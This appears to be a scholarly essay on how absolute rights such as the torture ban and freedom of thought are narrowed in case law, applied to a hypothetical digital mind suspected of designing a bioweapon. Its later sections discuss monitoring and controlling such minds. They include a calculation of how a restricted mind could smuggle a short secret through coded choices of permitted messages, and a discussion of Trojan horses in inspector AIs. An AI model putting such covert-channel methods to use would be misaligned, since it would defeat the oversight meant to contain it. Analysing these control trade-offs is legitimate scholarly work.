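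Records of abuse may be misleading. Christopher Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that monitors now look harder for abuse and count more acts as torture, so a country can seem to get worse while it improves. When he adjusted for these changing standards, he found that countries that had ratified the torture convention respected human rights more. This correlation does not show that ratification was the cause, because governments that intend to behave better may also be more willing to ratify.

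None of these studies compares an absolute ban with a narrow exception, and they could hardly do so, because every state that joins the convention accepts a ban without exceptions, at least on paper. More useful evidence comes from *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), in which Richard Carver and Lisa Handley examined 16 countries, including Israel, over 30 years. They found that practice mattered more than law. Torture fell most where the police actually let prisoners see a lawyer and a doctor promptly, notified their families and held them only in official places. Prosecuting torturers and inspecting prisons also helped, but complaint procedures made no measurable difference.

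Both exceptions depended on withholding the most effective safeguards. Israel did not let Tbeish see his lawyer for almost four weeks, including the two days when interrogators used special means. The CIA held its prisoners in secret, often without telling their families that they were alive. An official who believes that a prisoner knows about an imminent attack has an obvious reason to keep away a lawyer who might advise the prisoner to stay silent. But the lawyer is also the person most likely to point out that the official has made a mistake.

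## How absolute rights are narrowed without formal exceptions

Israel and the United States looked for exceptions to the ban on torture. A government that accepts the ban in full can still argue that what its officials did was not torture.

When a man complains that the police tapped his telephone, the judge can rule against him because the tap did not affect his privacy, or because it did but the police had a good enough reason. If the right were absolute, the police couldn't win by giving a good reason. The judge would then have to either ignore the facts that would have supported that reason, such as how dangerous the man is, or let them influence her view of what the right covers.

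### The five techniques

In 1971 police in Northern Ireland interrogated fourteen men detained under emergency powers. They hooded the men, made them stand against a wall in a painful posture, subjected them to continuous noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. Two spent 20 to 30 hours at the wall over four or five days, and developed acute psychiatric symptoms. British intelligence officers had taught these "five techniques" at a seminar, but nobody had authorised them in writing. The interrogations produced a great deal of intelligence, including the names of 700 IRA members.

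Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom over the techniques. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then investigated complaints before the court heard them, concluded that the techniques were torture, and the British government did not contest this. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1978) nevertheless held by thirteen votes to four that the techniques were not torture, although it held by sixteen votes to one that they were inhuman and degrading. The court reserved the word "torture", with its "special stigma", for deliberate inhuman treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering.

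The same judgment shows how the scope of an absolute ban can vary. One paragraph before confirming that Article 3 allows no exceptions, the court said that ill-treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to fall under it, and that this minimum is "relative". The minimum depends on the duration and effects of the treatment, and sometimes on the victim's sex, age and health.

Some treatment fell below the minimum severity required for a breach of Article 3. At Ballykinler army camp, police and soldiers forced dozens of detainees to do painful exercises. A local court called the treatment harsh and illegal and awarded one man £300, the most it could give. The European Court of Human Rights called the practice "discreditable and reprehensible" but found no breach of Article 3, after noting an inquiry's view that the exercises resulted from poor judgment, not an intention to hurt or degrade.

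The difference between torture and inhuman treatment had little practical effect for the fourteen men, because Article 3 forbids both, Britain had already renounced the techniques, and each man had received at least £10,000 in compensation. The difference mattered more under laws that single out torture, such as the American statute that government lawyers interpreted in 2002. EachOther's *The Five Techniques* reports that the lawyers' memoranda cited the techniques to justify American abuses. But Israel's Supreme Court cited the ruling in 1999 when it declared similar methods unlawful.

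In 1977 the British attorney general promised the court that Britain would never again use the techniques as an aid to interrogation. British soldiers used them in Iraq in 2003, and a prisoner named Baha Mousa died. It is hard to know whether a finding of torture would have made the soldiers or their commanders more careful.

In December 2014, Ireland asked the court to revise its 1978 judgment, after the Irish broadcaster RTÉ publicised documents from British archives. Ireland argued that the British government's psychiatric expert, Dr L., had misled the Commission. He had testified that the effects of the techniques were minor and short-lived, although he found serious and lasting symptoms in other victims who were claiming compensation. Ireland also accused Britain of deliberately withholding evidence. It said the case still mattered because Israel and the United States had relied on that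 ruling to deny that their own methods were torture.

In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights refused, by six votes to one, Ireland's request to revise the judgment. The court can revise a judgment only if someone discovers a new fact that might have decided the case, and it did not think Ireland had found one. Dr L.'s most damaging report dated from after his testimony and concerned a man with heart disease whose case the Commission had not examined in detail. Other documents showed that doctors at the time were unsure about the long-term effects. The Irish judge, Síofra O'Leary, dissented. Greene (2018), a legal scholar, found her opinion more persuasive than the majority's and thought the court had missed a chance to correct a wrong with a "pernicious effect across the globe".

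The European Court of Human Rights based its refusal on the rules for reopening cases. Amnesty International's *Hooded men torture ruling very disappointing says Amnesty* points out that the court did not say the techniques would fall short of torture today. The British government itself told the judges that their standards had risen since 1978. It cited *Selmouni v. France* (1999), in which the court had called for "greater firmness" in assessing breaches of Article 3. The boundary can therefore move in the victim's favour too, as it did again when the court held in *Bouyid* that a police officer's slap was degrading.

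### Deporting dangerous people

A state can also breach Article 3 by sending someone to a country where he faces a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. Governments have often asked the court to consider how dangerous that person is.

In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), Britain wanted to deport a Sikh separatist to India because it considered him a threat to national security. It argued that Article 3 contained an implied limitation for such people, or at least that the threat should count when the risk of ill-treatment was uncertain. The court rejected both arguments by twelve votes to seven. The dissenters thought a state could weigh the threat to its security against the risk of ill-treatment when the ill-treatment would happen in another country.

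Britain tried again in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), after Italy sought to deport Saadi, a Tunisian it suspected of terrorism. Britain intervened to support Italy and asked the court to weigh the risk to Saadi against the danger he posed or, alternatively, to require a dangerous person to show that ill-treatment was more likely than not. The Grand Chamber unanimously rejected both proposals. A man's dangerousness does not make the police in Tunis any less likely to torture him, so it is irrelevant to assessing that risk. Britain's alternative would have left the ban formally absolute but required stronger proof from the people governments most want to deport.

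Governments have had more success with diplomatic assurances, which are promises by the receiving country that it will not mistreat the person. An assurance is meant to remove the risk without changing the ban. The court found India's promises about Chahal insufficient, as it did Tunisia's general references to its laws and treaties. But in *Othman v. United Kingdom* (2012), it accepted that a detailed agreement with Jordan would protect the preacher Abu Qatada from ill-treatment. It still blocked his deportation, because a Jordanian court might have convicted him on evidence obtained by torture.

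A reliable promise not to torture a person makes him safer, so accepting one need not weaken the ban. But the government vouching for the promise also wants to remove him from the country, and if the promise is broken, he will already be in a foreign cell.

European governments have pressed for a narrower definition of inhuman and degrading treatment. In May 2025, nine of them published a letter calling for a new conversation about how the court interprets the Convention. On 10 December 2025, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states went further in the UK Government's *Joint Statement to the Conference of Ministers of Justice* (2025). They called Article 3 an absolute right, but said the scope of inhuman and degrading treatment "should be constrained to the most serious issues". They wanted to remain free to make "proportionate decisions" on expelling foreign criminals, including in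 cases about health care and prison conditions.

The 27 states asked the court to narrow Article 3 so that more expulsions would fall outside it and governments could weigh the interests in those cases themselves. They did not ask the court to apply a proportionality test within the article.

All 46 states adopted a milder text, the Chișinău Declaration, on 15 May 2026. *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*, from the immigration-law information service EIN, reproduces it. The ministers affirmed that Article 3 "contains no exceptions, and allows for no legitimate interference". They also wrote that the minimum level of severity must "remain high and constant" to avoid unnecessary constraints on extradition and expulsion. They added that poor health care abroad should prevent a removal only in very exceptional circumstances, and that diplomatic assurances may remove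 the risk of a violation.

The word "remain" implies that this is already the law, whereas the December statement was an open request for change. But a constant threshold is hard to reconcile with *Selmouni*, and the ministers themselves called the Convention a living instrument that judges should interpret in light of present-day conditions.

The declaration is a political statement and does not bind the court. The day before its adoption, the British government announced an "updated interpretation" of Article 3. In *The Chișinău Political Declaration*, published in Solicitors Journal, the barrister David Blundell replies that the declaration cannot create a new definition, although governments may cite it in national courts as evidence of a European consensus.

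In *The Chișinău Declaration*, the German legal scholar Thym (2026) thinks that such declarations can influence the judges, but that the judges decide how much influence they have. In June 2026 the Grand Chamber was considering three cases about migrants whom neighbouring states had allegedly helped across the border to exert political pressure. Thym expects the judgments to depend on what Article 3 requires, because states cannot justify breaching an absolute right.

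### A prisoner's convictions

Courts seldom find that a state has violated the *forum internum*, and this is part of what Bublitz calls the tragedy of absolute rights. *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003) is a rare case in which the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individual complaints under the ICCPR, found a breach. South Korea had imprisoned Yong-Joo Kang for national security offences and kept him in solitary confinement for thirteen years. The prison authorities offered inmates like him better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their political views. A later version of the scheme asked them to swear to obey the law. Kang refused. The Committee found that the scheme was coercive and discriminatory, and that it aimed to change prisoners' political opinions.

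Rollnert-Liern reports that Bublitz thinks the wrong in *Kang* was closer to manipulation than to classic coercion. In Bublitz's view, the authorities created and exploited psychological weaknesses that could lead a prisoner to form beliefs without reasoning. That interpretation would help a suspect whose captors changed its mind without force or threats. It would help less against an authority that wanted only to read the suspect's thoughts, not change them.

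The committee's reasoning is less absolute than its result. It described the system as a restriction on expression and on the *manifestation* of belief, and noted that South Korea had not shown the restriction was necessary for any permitted purpose. Under General Comment 22, no purpose could justify pressure on inner belief. So even in this case, the committee treated a prisoner's convictions partly as outward conduct, which a state may sometimes limit.

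### Flexible boundaries or hidden balancing

One explanation of this record is that absolute rights survive because judges can adjust their scope. If Article 3 covered every rough or humiliating act by an official, no state could comply with it, and judges would soon have to invent exceptions. A severity threshold lets them keep the ban strict for the worst acts. It also lets them rule on how much a prisoner suffered without weighing how many lives the interrogator hoped to save. For example, the European Court found that the five techniques violated Article 3 even though interrogators had obtained 700 names by using them.

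A less flattering explanation is that judges are balancing interests without admitting it. Ligthart, who had earlier helped devise a severity threshold for freedom of thought based on the circumstances of each case, argues that any such threshold ends in a judgment about proportionality. According to Rollnert-Liern, this puts a relative element into an absolute right. Hertz would let courts consider the intention behind an interference with thought as well as its effects and context, and argues that this flexibility is necessary because the right is absolute.

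One test for hidden balancing is whether the state's reasons affect where the right's boundary lies. In *Saadi* they did not, because the judges refused to let the danger Saadi posed change their estimate of the risk to him. There is more reason to suspect hidden balancing when judges consider an official's motive in deciding how severe his conduct was, as Strasbourg's case law allows. The 27 governments went further by asking for a definition that would let them expel more people.

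Even when hidden balancing leads to the right result, it can let a government avoid scrutiny. A government that interferes with a qualified right must give its reasons, and a court can check whether they are true and whether a milder measure would have worked. If the court decides instead that the right does not apply, the government may never have to answer those questions.

### What an authority would deny about a digital mind

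No treaty defines thought, so an authority that wanted to read the weapon designer's mind without challenging the absolute right could deny that the designer's computation is thought. Engineers could truthfully describe the designer's reasoning as numbers in a computer's memory, and the authority could call the inspection a diagnostic check. A scholar's narrow definition of thought might help the authority in court, but the authority could do much of the narrowing before any court became involved, by choosing what to call the data.

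The authority could also deny that the suspect is a person. Governments could not argue this in the human cases. Britain could dispute whether India would mistreat Chahal, but not that he was a person. Denying personhood would also do far more damage than denying that the computation is thought, because a suspect whose computation is not thought may still have a right to privacy and a right not to be tortured, while one that is not a person has neither. An authority that only wanted to look at a design would have removed every legal limit on what it could do to the mind.

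The authority would find it awkward to deny that the suspect thinks, because it believes that the suspect is designing a weapon and perhaps means to use it. It could reply that people say a chess program plans its moves without supposing that the program has an inner life. That is a fair point about moral status, since a machine might be able to design a weapon without being conscious, but it is a weaker point about thought, if thought includes reasoning. The authority would therefore probably do better to deny that the suspect is a person.

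The human record is a better guide to what governments will argue than to what judges will accept. Since 1989 the Strasbourg court has extended Article 3 to people facing deportation and even, as Thym notes, to some who would face extreme poverty, so judges might also extend the protection of thought to new kinds of mind. But someone would have to bring a case. Ireland could sue on behalf of the fourteen men because nobody doubted that the Convention protected them. A state suing on behalf of a digital mind would first have to persuade the court that the word "everyone" included it.

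## Whether an exception for mind inspection could be kept narrow

Suppose a government accepts that the weapon designer is a person, that its reasoning is thought, and that a threat to all of humanity could still justify reading those thoughts. The government then has to write rules that let officials read this mind without letting them read everyone's.

Suppose also that the suspect is a digital mind that manages drug supplies for a group of hospitals. It has ordered DNA that no hospital asked for, and it will not explain why. Officials think it is about as likely as not that the mind is designing a virus that could kill everyone. The government could choose between four arrangements:

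- Officials need a warrant from a judge before they read the mind.
- The law bans mind reading completely, but an official who breaks the ban can plead necessity at her trial.
- An automated inspector reads everything and reports almost nothing.
- Officials leave the mind's thoughts alone and control its computing power, its materials and its outward acts.

### A warrant before inspection

American lawyers have considered whether warrants, the usual way to authorise searches of private places, could cover thoughts. Blitz writes in *Searching Minds by Scanning Brains* (2017) that a forced brain scan is "almost certainly" a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. That protection is limited because the police may carry out a search once a judge approves it.

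Brookings' *Could the Government Get a Search Warrant for Your Thoughts?* considers the same problem. The version UCLA published argues that a right to stay silent means little if it does not protect the thoughts behind the silence. It warns that if the right against self-incrimination did not cover brain scans, the Fourth Amendment would be the only remaining protection, and a government might get a warrant for someone's thoughts.

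A warrant suits the hospital case fairly well. The order placed for DNA is evidence from outside the mind, so the judge does not have to rely on a test that might misread the mind. She can also limit the search to designs for a virus. But a mind may not store its thoughts by subject, so officials might have to go through patients' secrets and the suspect's private opinions to find the design.

An innocent mind that is inspected loses its privacy even if everyone obeyed the law. Slobogin (2025) discusses the legal scholar Sherry Colb, who thought that people should have no privacy protection in spaces they use for crime, but that the innocent have a privacy interest even against reasonable searches. On her view, an innocent mind would still have a complaint if it were searched under a valid warrant, which is a good reason to compensate it.

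Judges asked to sign Dershowitz's torture warrants would at least have to approve something horrible. A warrant for a painless mind reading would look much like one for a telephone tap, and a judge who signs many tap warrants might start to treat the two alike. The American wiretap law of 1968 allowed taps only for listed crimes, and Congress has since lengthened the list many times. A legislature could restrict mind warrants to cases involving weapons of mass destruction, but after the next kidnapping, the child's parents would ask why the police couldn't use the machine to find him.

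### A ban with a necessity defence afterwards

In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court tried to reserve the necessity defence for interrogators who improvise in a crisis. Mind reading can't be improvised the way a beating can, because someone has to build the tool, test it and train people to use it before the emergency begins. If the mind is artificial, an official might borrow the tools its developers use for maintenance. But a government that built its own mind reader in case it needed to break the law would be planning the crime before any crisis arose.

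Secrecy is a bigger problem. A torture victim remembers what happened and may have injuries to show a doctor. A digital mind might never learn that officials had read it, in which case it would not complain and the officials would never have to defend themselves in court. Gross's proposal of open disobedience has the same weakness, because officials could keep the reading secret.

Without a record of every access to the mind's memory, a ban on mind reading might restrain only honest officials. The hardware could log each access and send the log to a court that officials could not influence. If this worked, the ban would be easier to enforce than the ban on torture, which usually happens where nobody else can see it.

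An official in the hospital case who was only 50 per cent sure would risk prison by reading the mind, so she would probably pause it instead. Pausing is the right decision if it removes the danger, but a terrible one if a copy elsewhere is about to release the virus and only reading this mind would reveal where.

### Bostrom and Shulman's inspector

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to search private computers without letting any legitimately private information out. Their proposal is only a few lines long, and it works like this:

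1. The authority uses a digital mind as the inspector. The inspector's source code is open, so everyone affected can check how it works.
2. The inspector gets full access to the hardware, including any minds running on it.
3. It looks for criminal activity.
4. It reports only whether criminal activity is taking place.
5. It discards its memories of the inspection.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a similar system for enforcing treaties between states that distrust each other. Teams of digital monitors, with members from each side, would look for violations. The monitors could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that neither side could use what they had learned to attack the other.

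In the hospital case, the inspector would read the whole mind and answer yes or no. If it answered no, officials would learn nothing else about the mind or its patients. No human could read the mind out of curiosity, and there would be no file for a blackmailer to steal or a later government to search. The inspector would also forget the weapon design, which is an advantage over an ordinary search because a human inspector who found the design would then know how to kill everyone.

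But the inspector still reads the suspect's thoughts. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* jokes that a police dog's sniff reveals no other private information "except perhaps to the dog". A dog that smells a suitcase cannot understand the love letters in it, but a digital inspector could. Suppose a man reads a stranger's diary after taking a drug that will make him forget the afternoon. The stranger has less to fear than if he would remember, but could still reasonably object.

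### Drug dogs and binary searches

American lawyers call a search "binary" if it reveals only whether something illegal is present. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for driving six miles per hour over the limit. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, a colleague who had heard about the stop on the radio walked a drug dog around the car. The dog reacted at the boot, where the troopers found marijuana, all in less than ten minutes. Caballes was sentenced to twelve years in prison.

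The court held, by six votes to two, that the troopers had not needed a reason to suspect Caballes of carrying drugs. It reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, so a sniff that reveals only contraband does not invade privacy that the Fourth Amendment protects. In an earlier case, *Kyllo*, police had pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for marijuana lamps. The majority distinguished that case because the imager could also detect lawful activity, such as when someone took her nightly bath.

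If the reasoning in *Illinois v. Caballes* applied to digital minds, an inspector that reported only crimes would not be conducting a search, so the authority could send it into every mind without a warrant or any suspicion. Justices Souter and Ginsburg, who dissented, worried that police could now take drug-sniffing dogs past every parked car. *The Two Unanswered Questions of Illinois v. Caballes* (Simmons, 2005) recounts that Justice Brennan, dissenting in an earlier case, had imagined police scanning everyone who passed a street corner for cocaine.

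The ruling concerned a car on a public road. According to *Use of Dogs and Other "Binary" Investigative Techniques to Discover Contraband*, it left open whether police could use a dog outside a home, and various state courts have rejected the argument for homes. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that taking a drug dog onto a front porch is a search because the police physically enter private property. If a mind deserves at least as much protection as a house, even American law might require the inspector to have a warrant.

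The comparison with contraband is also weak. The majority described marijuana as something "no individual has any right to possess". If freedom of thought is absolute, a person has a right to every thought, and a parliament cannot change that by passing a law. A weapon design may also have innocent owners, such as a researcher trying to develop a vaccine, so the inspector has to judge what a mind intends to do, whereas a dog only has to recognise a smell.

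### Souter's objection about error rates

Souter objected that the majority had assumed dogs do not make mistakes, and he called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". A study that Illinois itself had cited found that dogs in artificial tests gave false alarms 12.5 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the search. After an alert, the police open the boot and see whatever is inside, which may be only the owner's private papers. Souter therefore thought courts should treat the sniff as the first step of an ordinary search.

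The majority answered that nobody had shown that a mistaken alert itself reveals anything private. That may be true, but the search that follows the alert does reveal private things. This problem would be worse with Bostrom and Shulman's inspector. If it answers yes, officials cannot ask it why, because it has forgotten. They must either punish the inspected mind because of an unexplained answer or read that mind themselves, which defeats the purpose of the inspector. They could send another copy of the inspector, but it would probably make the same mistake.

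Simmons shows that drug dogs have the same base-rate problem as the test for screening digital minds. If a dog sniffs 1,000 suspects and reacts to 100, of whom 90 have drugs, 90 per cent of its alerts are correct. If police use the same dog on 100,000 members of the public, of whom only nine have drugs, fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are correct.

Simmons supports binary searches but thinks the majority demanded too little accuracy, and that Souter demanded too much because no method is always right. He would make prosecutors prove that a method's alerts are correct often enough to meet a standard close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. They would need results from actual police work as well as from tests.

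Simmons's standard would be hard to meet in a search for weapon designers, because an authority that had never caught one would have no record of correct alerts to show a judge. He also does not count missed offenders as a constitutional problem, because they lose no privacy, so he would accept a program that flagged only the most obvious cases. That is sensible for detecting drugs, but a program that missed one weapon designer might fail to prevent the catastrophe that justified it.

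Both dissenters treated bombs differently from drugs. Souter wrote that whether a search is reasonable depends partly on "demonstrated risk", and that searches for deadly materials might be reasonable where searches for marijuana were not. An inspector that could report only weapons of mass destruction would fit this view better than one that reported every crime.

### Who decides what the inspector reports

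Bostrom and Shulman do not restrict their inspector to emergencies. They expect that laws on wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs might also apply inside computers once most people and businesses are there. An inspector that reports criminal activity would enforce any criminal law the legislature passed. In a country that punished apostasy, an inspector working as designed would report people who had left their religion.

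Perfect enforcement could make even decent laws oppressive. Souter thought it remarkable that police had stopped Caballes for driving at 71 on an interstate highway, and few drivers would want a machine to report every such offence. Simmons (2019) is more favourable in *Binary Searches and the Potential for 100 Percent Enforcement*, where he calls binary searches a uniquely productive kind of surveillance. In his earlier article he argued that an accurate drug detector could make worse practices obsolete, such as stopping drivers who fit a profile. That is a benefit where police already search many people, but if the authority does not yet read minds, the inspector has no such practice to replace.

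A government could also change the reporting rule later. Simmons describes a scanner that shows police the outline of every metal object under a person's clothes. The manufacturer could make it binary by replacing the display with software that alerts police only to guns, but someone could put the display back. The inspector has the same weakness because it already reads everything, and only its reporting rule limits what officials learn. A government could update every copy of the inspector in an afternoon, whereas training a drug dog takes two to six weeks.

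Open source code would make a secret change harder if outsiders could confirm that the published code was the code running, though they still might not understand it. In discussing AIs that could enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman warn that one side might hide a "Trojan horse" that the other could not find. They suggest that the less sophisticated side should build the AI and the more sophisticated side should check it. If digital minds were smarter than humans, humans would build the inspector and digital minds would check it. This would give the minds some say in how the authority searched them, but humans might not be able to build an inspector that understood minds smarter than their own.

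Openness would not stop a government from changing the rule in public. Israel's judges widened their exception for interrogators in published judgments, and a frightened parliament could just as openly add to the list of things the inspector reports. Shulman wrote in 2010 that the capacity to monitor everyone in such detail could help ban weapons of mass destruction or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

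The suspect also could not refuse. Ginsburg pointed out that a bus passenger can refuse when an officer asks to search her bag, but she cannot refuse a dog sniff. How much this matters depends on what limits on searches are for. The legal scholar Lawrence Rosenthal, in an abstract posted by Chapman University (2014), distinguishes two views of the Fourth Amendment. The first is that it protects people from unjustified intrusions, so an accurate inspector that revealed only serious crimes might be acceptable. The second is that it keeps society free by limiting how far the government can investigate. The inspector would be unacceptable on the second view even if it never made a mistake, because nobody could keep any thought from it.

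### Controls that leave thought alone

A ticking-bomb argument requires that nothing else will work, so the authority has to consider less intrusive measures before it reads the mind. Some of the hardware controls that Bostrom and Shulman want would not require reading anyone's thoughts. The authority could limit a mind's computing power, count its copies and record where they run, much as an electricity company meters a house without watching the people in it. *Kyllo* is a reason for caution even with these measures, because very detailed measurements might reveal much about what the mind was doing.

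The authority could also control materials. In the hospital case, the supplier could refuse to send the DNA. The authority could control outward acts by delaying the mind's messages and having someone read them. That would interfere with the mind's right to private correspondence, but that right is only a qualified one.

A finished design has to leave the mind before it can hurt anyone. This is true even if, as a defender of inspection can reply, the design is complete before the mind does anything outwardly suspicious and a single message might then be enough.

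Shulman's rule that treaty monitors may send only short public messages could apply to the suspect too. Suppose the hospital mind may send one message a minute, chosen from a fixed list of sixteen that includes "order more insulin". Each choice can carry four bits of hidden information to an accomplice who knows the code. A design that takes up one megabyte, or eight million bits, would need two million messages and almost four years to send. But 200 characters, enough for a dangerous idea such as Bostrom's imaginary recipe for easy nukes, would need only about 400 messages and less than seven hours.

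The defender's reply therefore works only in some cases. If the weapon needs a long design or unusual materials, outward controls may be enough. If the secret is short, the authority may have to cut the mind off completely, which could kill patients if the hospitals cannot manage without it. Reading the mind might then do less harm. It might also be necessary if the design has already leaked.

Outward controls have drawbacks too. An innocent suspect might prefer a short inspection to months of restrictions. A government with the power to slow down a suspected weapon designer can also use that power against its critics, although they could still think in private about what the government was doing to them.

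A government could combine the arrangements by trying outward controls first and requiring a warrant before sending in an inspector that reported only weapons of mass destruction. The warrant would prevent the authority from screening everybody, and the inspector would reveal less than a human search. This combination would be narrower than either measure alone, though a later legislature could remove the warrant requirement and keep the inspector.

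| Arrangement | Wrongness: what happens to the suspect | Knowledge: how it deals with uncertainty | Spread: how it could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant before inspection | Officials read its private thoughts, even if it is innocent | A judge can insist on evidence from outside the mind | Legislators add more crimes, and judges approve requests routinely |
| Ban with a necessity defence | Officials may still read its thoughts, but the law forbids it | The official risks prison if she is wrong | Officials read minds secretly, unless a reliable log exposes them |
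| Automated inspector | No human learns its thoughts, but it cannot keep any from the inspector | False alarms are common if the authority screens everyone, and the inspector cannot explain its answer | One change to the reporting rule could affect every mind at once |
| Outward controls only | Its thoughts stay private, but it may lose much of its freedom to act | Officials need not know who is guilty, but may miss a short message or a hidden copy | The government uses its power over hardware against critics, but cannot search their thoughts |
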